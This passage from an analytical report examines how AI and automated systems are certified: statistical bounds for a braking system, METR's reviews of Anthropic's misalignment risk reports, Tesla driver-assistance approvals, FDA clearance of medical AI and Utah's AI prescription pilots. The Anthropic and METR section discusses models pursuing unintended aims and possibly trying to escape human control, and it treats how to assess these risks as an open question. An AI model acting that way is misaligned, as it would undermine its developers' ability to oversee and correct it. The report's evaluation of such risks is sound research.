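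Levy and Perl present this as an illustration. They report no measurements from a real braking system and don't say how many pictures the developer would need. The number can be estimated from Hoeffding's inequality, the formula they use for the margin. In its standard form, it requires ln(1/α) / 2*t*² samples for a margin of *t* at a confidence of 1 − α. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion pictures, and a computer that checked a million pictures a second would need some 73,000 years. Levy and Perl call the inequality "notoriously conservative", and counting failures directly would take far fewer trials, about 4.6 billion without a failure. The method is much more practical for looser limits, since a margin of half a percentage point takes only about 92,000 pictures.

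The bell curve is supposed to let the developer test fewer disturbed copies of each picture by calculating the chance of events too rare to observe. But a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and a few thousand copies can't show whether the curve still fits that far out. In a check on a language model, the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer, an error small enough for most purposes but more than a million times as large as one in a billion.

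The case study has other gaps that matter for road safety. It starts with pictures that the system gets right, so it measures how often a disturbance makes a correct answer wrong and leaves out pedestrians whom the system misses in clear conditions. The limit is a rate per hour, but the tests measure a rate per picture, and Levy and Perl don't explain how to convert between them when a camera takes many pictures a second.

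Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate would not cover fairness, explanations, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed domain. Testing with random disturbances can also miss a narrow but dangerous weakness. The method suits language models poorly because typing errors in a prompt often produce scores that don't follow a bell curve. In such cases, they suggest narrowing the domain until the scores do. This is statistically reasonable, but the certificate could then cover the conditions that suit the method rather than the ones users meet.

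Aviation is also a less encouraging precedent than it looks. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody established that limit by flying one aircraft and counting failures. Aviation authorities rely heavily on tracing and inspecting how engineers designed the software, and Levy and Perl point out that nobody can inspect a neural network that way.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

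Neither proposal is in use for frontier models. Instead, developers write their own arguments, which outsiders sometimes review. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published one for its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, on eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour. The evidence for this claim includes tests, along with experience with earlier Anthropic models, which is the sort of background knowledge the statisticians recommend using. The report lists several limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

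METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

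METR had come to a similar split verdict in May about a different section of Anthropic's previous report. That section argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the section's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found problems with the survey's sample size and wording, and one missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own evaluations.

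In both reviews, the evaluators thought that the safety claim was probably true but that the developer had not shown it. A government endorsement of the claim would have left out the second point. METR's reason in October was the models' limited capability, and that argument weakens whenever a developer releases a more capable model. This was already a practical concern by November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR extensive non-public data for this review, so outside access can improve quite quickly when a developer agrees to it.

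Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that verification is the right goal yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the models and the investigators. Her position is close to the case for publishing without certifying, though her reason, that scientists have not yet agreed on what to measure for this risk, is more basic than the worry that a certifier might set the wrong pass mark.

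## Two official findings that Tesla's driver assistance makes driving safer

Testing a car is simpler than testing a frontier model in one respect, because people agree on what to measure. A safer car has fewer crashes over the same distance, so a regulator has to count crashes and miles and compare the car with similar ones. An American and a Dutch authority have vouched for the safety of Tesla's driver assistance, nine years apart. The American authority left out many of the miles, and the Dutch one has not published its counts.

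### The American finding of a 40% drop in crashes

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. The US regulator NHTSA investigated Tesla's system and closed the case on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. NHTSA also wrote in its closing report that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers.

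NHTSA calculated how many crashes with airbag deployments the cars had per million miles, before and after they received Autosteer. Counting airbag deployments is sensible because it excludes minor bumps. But the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on, so even a sound result would have shown the effect of having Autosteer installed rather than the effect of using it. Tesla supplied all the data. NHTSA published the rates without the numbers of crashes and miles behind them, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation or work out its margin of error.

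Quality Control Systems, a Maryland firm with no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors, asked for the data in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA then refused the request, saying that release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". It also argued that its method was part of a confidential deliberation, but the judge was unconvinced and described the method as a "straightforward mathematical calculation", according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. The government released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm published its reanalysis in 2019 as *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*.

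The spreadsheet covers 43,781 cars. It lists 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million miles), a 39% fall in the crash rate. NHTSA calculated the rates correctly from these totals, but it counted the miles incorrectly.

NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it instead. If the two readings match, they give the mileage at installation, but for most cars they differ or at least one is missing. NHTSA ignored the miles between the two readings, and if the earlier reading was missing, it counted no miles before installation.

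| What the data contain about installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading (NHTSA apparently assumed the car came with Autosteer) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
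| Other incomplete records | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

(The negative number is there because NHTSA subtracted miles for eleven cars whose final reading was missing.)

In the third and fourth rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer was installed, in cars that it counted as having driven zero miles by then. These crashes raised the crash rate before Autosteer, which made Autosteer look better. Without them, the earlier rate is 1.05 crashes per million miles, and the drop after installation shrinks from 39% to 22%.

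The gaps in the second row matter even more. They total about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the mileage NHTSA counted before installation for those cars. If half of those miles came before Autosteer was installed and half after, and the 18 crashes are still left out, both rates are about 0.72 and the fall disappears. The 40% therefore evidently depended on how NHTSA treated the missing readings. The even split isn't a better estimate, because nobody knows how to divide the miles, and Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were not random.

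### Why the reanalysis doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row have complete records. Their crash rate rose by 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, whereas NHTSA found a decrease.

These cars are 13% of the total and had 96 airbag crashes. By a simple calculation, the 95% range for the increase is roughly 4% to 143%, so most of it could be due to chance. The sample also leaves out cars that were wrecked before they could receive Autosteer but includes cars wrecked afterwards, so the crash rate could rise after installation even if Autosteer made no difference.

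Quality Control Systems Corp. did not vouch for the records either. Its own statistical model gave an even larger increase, but also implied that a car becomes less likely to crash the further it drives. This might be because the records are wrong, or only because damaged cars spend time off the road. A better study would have included Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, but NHTSA had not asked Tesla for data on those cars.

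Autopilot may still prevent some crashes. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance records, found in 2018 that enabling it was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, though it found no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. But NHTSA's data did not establish that Autopilot prevents crashes, and the agency could have known this in January 2017, because its spreadsheet already showed that readings were missing.

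### How Tesla used the American figure

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted NHTSA's sentence on Twitter the day it appeared, and Bloomberg ran a headline saying the finding had "vindicated" Autopilot. According to Safety Research & Strategies, Tesla repeated the 40% figure for about a year and a half when its cars crashed. By May 2018, after journalists had pressed for the basis of the claim, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory", but it did not release the data for another six months.

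This is fairly good evidence of mild entrenchment. The agency backed away from the figure within sixteen months, but only under pressure, and in the meantime it defended keeping the evidence secret. Quality Control Systems Corp. argues that the delay turned a weak claim into a policy of tolerating Autopilot crashes, since NHTSA had not reopened its investigation by February 2019 despite further serious crashes. That is harder to establish. NHTSA had closed the case because it found no defect, and it might have done so without the 40% figure.

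### What the Dutch authority claimed in 2026

RDW had already approved Autopilot for Europe in 2015. A year later, a spokeswoman said the name could mislead drivers, but she wasn't sure whether RDW would act on this (Fortune, 2016).

The system that RDW approved on 10 April 2026, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, does much more. It steers, brakes and accelerates in towns as well as on motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they remain responsible and must be ready to take over immediately. Sensors check that they are watching the road, and the system locks out a driver who keeps looking away.

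RDW called correct use of the system a positive contribution to road safety. In April it also said the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver so strictly. In June RDW changed the wording to "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems".

The June wording is closer to the question RDW had to decide. Some of the system's features conflict with existing EU rules, so Tesla needed an exemption for new technology. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), applicants for this exemption must show that their product is at least as safe as one that meets the current requirements. A system could meet that standard without preventing any crashes.

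RDW based its claim that the system improves road safety mostly on the argument that driver assistance supports drivers in their tasks, not on measurements. But a system that does most of the driving may also make people less attentive, and data are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### The evidence behind the Dutch approval

RDW did much more work than NHTSA had. Its assessment took over 18 months and included more than 3,000 hours of testing on test tracks and public roads, with over 1,000 test runs of its own. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW did not say that its experts had rerun the analysis from the raw data.

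RDW's comparison was also better designed than NHTSA's, which compared the same cars at different times. RDW compared test cars using FSD Supervised with the newest Teslas that lacked it and met European safety rules. Any difference between the groups could therefore, in principle, show what the system adds to the safety technology that EU law already requires, a question the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had asked in April.

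However, 1.8 million kilometres is too short a distance to compare crash rates. Figures that Tesla later published for the Netherlands imply about 0.7 collisions per million kilometres when its cars are driven manually on roads other than motorways. At that rate, drivers without the system would have had about 1.3 collisions in 1.8 million kilometres, so even zero collisions with the system would not have shown that it was safer. RDW presumably relied on more common events, such as hard braking or moments when the driver had to take over. These can be useful warning signs, but officials would need further evidence that cars with fewer of them also have fewer crashes.

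Who was driving also matters. Finland's test permits were for Tesla's own drivers. If the European data came from drivers like these, RDW may have compared ordinary owners with professionals who expected the system to make mistakes.

ETSC asked nine questions in its letter, including how hands-off driving affects reaction times, whether RDW had tested the system at night, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely on the system too much over weeks or months. In June, RDW described its procedure but gave no test results. It later refused to release its test documents, citing manufacturers' confidentiality, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to withhold details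 of the tests.

Other European regulators have seen some of the evidence. Norway's road authority told Reuters that the data it had reviewed from RDW differed from the statistics on Tesla's website. The authority has also told drivers that Tesla's published claims are more favourable than the data regulators are reviewing. This is an improvement on 2017, when nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla could check the evidence, but the public still has to trust the regulators.

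### Tesla's disputed American statistics

In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had sent the Dutch and Swedish authorities US statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. One was that Teslas using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Tesla had compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a national rate that included much milder crashes, and its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet. Tesla also claimed that the system could have saved 32,000 lives, on the assumption that it would replace every vehicle in the country, including motorcycles and freight trucks.

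The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that these figures "played no part in the RDW's positive assessment". *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that he refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW likewise said that it does not rely on marketing claims, though publishing the European results would have been a more convincing reply. If these statements are true, the flaws in Tesla's American statistics are a reason to distrust its advertising but not, by themselves, the approval.

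### What 24 million kilometres can show

In June, the minister and RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents".

By the rule of three, having no relevant incidents over that distance is consistent with a rate of up to one per 8 million kilometres. The cars covered the 24 million kilometres in just under ten weeks, so at the same pace they could still have about 16 such incidents a year. Whether that would be acceptable depends on what counts as a relevant incident, which RDW's explanation did not define.

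It can't mean any collision, because Tesla itself reported three in the Netherlands by 5 June, over 23.6 million kilometres, although RDW could not immediately confirm this to Sterling. Others supplied their own interpretations. The minister spoke of no "noteworthy" incidents, while Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) used the phrase "serious incidents".

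RDW came closest to giving a definition in December, when it reported no relevant incidents requiring its intervention since April, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). If that is the test, the clean record partly reflects RDW's own decisions, because an incident would count only if RDW thought it had to intervene. As NodoZone pointed out, the system could have made many mistakes that drivers corrected. RDW gave no figures for such mistakes or for the distance driven by then.

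Tesla's numbers are more informative. All three collisions happened on non-motorway roads, where the system had driven 7.0 million kilometres. Alvarez (2026), in *Netherlands*, reports that people driving Teslas themselves on the same kinds of road had 109 collisions in 152.9 million kilometres. Tesla concluded that the system was 1.6 times safer there. If the system had the same collision rate as manual driving, it would have had five collisions on average over 7.0 million kilometres, and three or fewer about 27% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a benefit, no benefit or some harm.

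Drivers also choose when to turn the system on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for its European application, acknowledges that the company's fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. If people take over in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, the kilometres driven with the system on are easier than those driven without it.

Tesla's way of counting collisions may leave out some that involve cyclists, which are among the most important to count in a country with so many of them. According to Alvarez, Tesla counts a collision if an airbag goes off or the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres an hour. A two-tonne car that hits a cyclist at 50 kilometres an hour slows by about 2 kilometres an hour if the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. Unless Tesla has another way to detect such a crash, it might not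 count it, however badly the cyclist was hurt.

A record this short provides almost no evidence about the risk of death. If ordinary driving causes one death per 150 million kilometres, a plausible order of magnitude for a rich country, an equally dangerous system would cover 24 million kilometres without a death about 85% of the time. A system twice as dangerous would do so about 73% of the time.

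RDW has made one useful change to the usual procedure by requiring Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. Over time the reports could show whether the April claim was right. Outsiders could judge that only if RDW published the number of collisions of each type and the distance driven on each type of road.

### How the Dutch approval spread to other countries

An ordinary vehicle approval from one EU country is valid in all of them. An approval granted under an exemption for new technology is provisional at first and applies only in the country that granted it. That country's authority then asks the European Commission for permission to extend the approval, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. In the meantime, each state can choose whether to recognise the provisional approval on its own territory.

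Lithuania and then Estonia had authorised Tesla FSD by the end of May, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark had joined them by 12 June, when ETSC wrote to the transport ministers of nearly all the other member states. ETSC repeated that no public evidence supported RDW's safety claim, and noted that American authorities were investigating the US version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras can't see properly. RDW responds to such concerns by saying that the European software is different and not comparable. That is a fair point, but it also means that favourable American data can't be used as evidence for the European version.

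By 1 December the system was authorised in the Netherlands and eleven other member states. Treating these as twelve separate pieces of support could count the same evidence more than once, depending on what each country did before it agreed. In May a Greek regulator said that the country aimed to approve the system, and cited data from "the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a large drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not tell Reuters whether these were Tesla's own statistics. An approval on that basis would add nothing to the Dutch evidence, and might rest on weaker evidence.

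Finland's transport agency, Traficom, looked more closely at the system. It viewed the system positively overall and said it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. But it was concerned that a driver who has to take over must first move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning. It also questioned how the system overtakes on winding, hilly roads, and a setting that allowed speeds up to 50% above the detected limit. Traficom had not reached a decision by late June. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve the system as it stood, because of speeding and weak driver monitoring.

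Tesla has since changed the system. RDW approved the changes along with a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which RDW says was Tesla's own idea. NodoZone reports that Tesla has restricted drivers' ability to exceed speed limits. Objections from other countries probably had some influence on this restriction, since the speed setting was one of their main complaints. If so, a second authority's review can lead to changes in a system that the first has already approved, at least when the second is willing to refuse approval.

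The EU-wide decision is still open. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). The committee has met twice on the system without voting. In October, Germany's transport minister supported fast approval (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). The next meeting has been moved from 1 to 15 December, and its draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026).

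A yes vote would require the Commission to adapt EU law to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Any manufacturer could then use the technology. An approval based on evidence the public has not seen would therefore help set the standard for the whole industry.

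## What clearance of medical AI shows, and what people take it to show

Most US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decisions on medical AI rest on a comparison, as did the Dutch approval of Tesla's system. The FDA's usual route, 510(k) clearance, requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Of 691 AI devices the FDA had allowed onto the market by 2023, 668 (97%) were cleared this way, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

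### What the FDA asks of a new device

The company chooses the predicate and argues that its own device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. It does not have to run a prospective trial on patients. Software that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans could get clearance by finding about as many bleeds in stored scans as its predicate does. That result would not show whether patients live longer when their doctors use the software.

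Two other routes have stricter requirements. The De Novo route, for new kinds of device without a suitable predicate, requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, is the only route that leads to what the FDA calls approval. Only three of the 691 AI devices went through it.

As with SAFETY Act products, one comparison can rest on another. Suppose the first device in a chain of predicates finds 90% of bleeds, and the FDA accepts each new device if it comes within two percentage points of the one before. The fifth successor could find only 80%, even though no device was more than two points worse than its predicate. The FDA has no such fixed margin, and new devices are often better than their predicates, but the comparison doesn't guarantee improvement.

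In practice, 510(k) clearances form chains, with one cleared device serving as the predicate for the next. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* traced the main predicates of the AI devices given 510(k) clearance in 2024. Of the 141 predicates, 137 had themselves been cleared through the 510(k) route, and 50 did not use AI.

A predicate can also be quite unlike the new device. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* looked at products for intensive care and found that most differed from their predicates in small ways, such as a newer algorithm or the exclusion of children. Three had predicates meant for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image. In such cases the predicate's record provides little evidence about the new device, so the evidence comes almost entirely from the company's own tests.

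### Cleared but not approved

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a finding of substantial equivalence, which clears a device for sale, "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A seller who creates the impression of official approval by citing the clearance is guilty of misbranding. The FDA has sent companies warning letters over such claims, and the law firm Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) presents those letters as a lesson for other companies.

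This rule is stronger than the Department of Homeland Security's advice to sellers under the SAFETY Act, because breaking it is itself an offence. But it covers only sellers, and other people freely use "approved" for cleared devices. A 2025 paper in a leading medical journal is titled *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, although nearly all such devices are cleared rather than approved. Patients are unlikely to distinguish the two terms if medical researchers and their editors don't.

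Sellers also overstate clearances without using the word "approved". *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with the FDA's public summaries. About 13% were marketed as using AI when their clearance did not cover it, and another 7% were debatable. Marketing for the other four-fifths was consistent with the clearance, so most companies seem to describe at least this part of their clearance fairly.

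### How much evidence cleared devices have

In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that 226 of 521 authorised AI devices (43%) had no published clinical validation. Later counts cover more devices and have very different results, largely because the researchers counted different things.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public documents on 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and none for 218 (24%). The documents didn't make clear whether the other 180 had one.

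Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device authorised up to December 2025. They found trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%). Three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

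The figure of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial that a summary didn't link to. Some devices may also not need a trial of this kind. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and a program that outlines an organ or sharpens an image may need only proof that it does so accurately. The low count is more worrying for software that tells a doctor whom to treat first, since a correct alert doesn't help the patient if the doctor ignores it or would have acted anyway.

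Still, both 2026 counts support the federal rule's narrow reading of clearance. A hospital that knows only that the FDA has cleared a device can't assume that anyone has published a clinical study of it, and should assume that nobody has shown it helps patients.

### Recalls

Recalls give some idea of how often the FDA clears devices with serious faults. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

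That comparison may be unfair to AI devices, because many are new, and one cleared in late 2023 could only have had an early recall by November 2024. But when Lee and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated that 3.4% of devices are recalled within the first year and 8.2% within five years. About two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years are therefore recalled in the first, so the early cluster seems to be real.

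Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. Devices without a clinical study fared worse:

| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Tested products had a recall rate two-thirds lower than untested ones, but much of that gap may have causes other than testing. Products that combine software with a machine had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and a machine can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a product included a machine and for other features, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both figures was far larger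 than the difference between them.

Their adjustment may also remove part of the effect of testing, because it includes the kinds of problem that users had reported, and poor testing could lead to recalls by letting such problems through. Lee and colleagues adjusted for neither reported problems nor hardware, and found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation. The true effect of testing could therefore lie anywhere between the two results.

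A recall is also an imperfect sign of a bad device. It may only be a correction, such as a software update, and it happens only if someone notices the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early, but the companies' products may also have more users, who find more faults.

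### Experiments on how people read official marks

Most people will never see a 510(k) summary, so it matters what they take the FDA's name to mean. The best experiments on this are about drugs. In a randomised trial of nearly 3,000 American adults, published in 2011, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin found that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Drug approval guarantees neither, though it requires much more evidence than 510(k) clearance.

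The trial also tested whether a short explanation would help participants choose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. Without the explanation, 59% chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks. When told that lower cholesterol doesn't always mean fewer heart attacks, 71% did, but nearly three in ten still chose the drug with weaker evidence.

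Single words can also affect how people judge a drug. The FDA can label a drug a "breakthrough" on early evidence, sometimes before anyone knows whether it extends life. In a 2015 study, Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues showed about 600 people short descriptions of a new cancer drug. Of those who read only the facts, 11% thought the drug was very or completely effective, compared with about a quarter of those whose description also called it a "breakthrough". The word "promising" had much the same effect, so people may have been responding more to an encouraging word than to the drug's official status.

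The evidence is thinner for AI. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about a certification label for AI systems and found that it raised their trust in the systems and their stated willingness to use them, more so when the stakes were higher. Supporters of certification hope for this effect, but the survey can't show whether people trusted the label more than its criteria deserved. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same label, backed by strong evidence for one group and weak evidence for the other, and checking whether readers can tell the difference.

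None of these studies covered cleared medical software, but people who overrate a drug approval would probably overrate a clearance too, since both carry the FDA's name.

### Utah's pilots

Clearance is a one-time decision that doesn't lapse if the company never produces better evidence. Utah has instead tried giving an AI system more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. A state office can waive certain rules for a company for a year while it collects data.

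Doctronic, whose AI renews medicines that a doctor has already prescribed, was the first medical product to use this for prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials signed in October 2025. Patients prove their identity, photograph the bottle or label, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The AI then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start new medicines or renew controlled drugs.

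In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began to offer first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service is for adults, covers only creams and similar treatments, and excludes severe acne. Both pilots loosen a doctor's review in three stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes for the acne service:

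| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Some each week |
| Error rate that a clean first stage leaves open | 1.2% | 3% |
| Error rate that two clean stages leave open | 0.24% | 0.6% |

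(The last two rows apply the rule of three and treat each patient as one independent trial.)

Doctronic's evidence beforehand was its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI agreed with the human clinician on the main diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. These results are respectable, but urgent care mostly tests whether the AI can work out what is wrong with someone who feels ill. To renew prescriptions safely, it must spot the occasional patient who feels fine but should stop the medicine, perhaps because their kidneys are failing. Nolla Health's evidence is closer to that task. It says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, which still leaves disagreement in up to one case in 25.

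The first stage partly makes up for weak evidence, because a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. It is a weaker test of the AI, because the reviewing doctor sees the AI's decision and, if busy, may agree to a doubtful renewal that they would not have written themselves. The rate of agreement would be a fairer measure if some doctors decided without seeing the AI's answer.

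The agreement also lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score. In April 2026 the state said that "consistent safety" in the first stage was a condition for moving to the second. Officials will therefore have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results, when the company and the state both have reasons to continue.

### Objections from the medical board

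The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, complained in a letter on 20 April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still checking every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That was a fair defence of the first stage, but it did not show whether the AI would be safe without the doctors.

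Two weeks later the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged more candidly that the safety of AI renewals in ordinary use "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because nobody knows how the people who choose the service differ from other patients. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of about 190 medicines. It also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days, and that Doctronic delete a clause in its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

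The state had asked several doctors and pharmacists to review the list before launch, but flecainide was still on it. The proposal to remove the drug followed public criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, not data from the pilot. This is a reason to make such permissions easy for officials to revise and to let critics see the terms. The episode seems to have influenced the acne agreement, which bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

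### What Utah has and has not vouched for

Both agreements say they are not an endorsement or approval by the state. Doctronic may not mention its agreement in advertising without written permission. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne service, is looser and allows factual statements that don't imply endorsement.

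The state has been less careful in its own publicity. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that the office "has approved" the pilot and that the system could widen access while keeping "the same safety and quality standards patients expect". The pilot exists because nobody yet knows whether the standards are the same. Approving a pilot is also legally distinct from approving the AI in it, but few patients will make that distinction.

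Federal law adds another uncertainty. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the acne system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it would not intervene in the renewal pilot. A patient could easily mistake a decision not to intervene for a finding of safety.

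### The case for permission before proof

The AI can renew a prescription in minutes, and Utah defends its approach by arguing that delay also kills people. The May memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also says that 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider and that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

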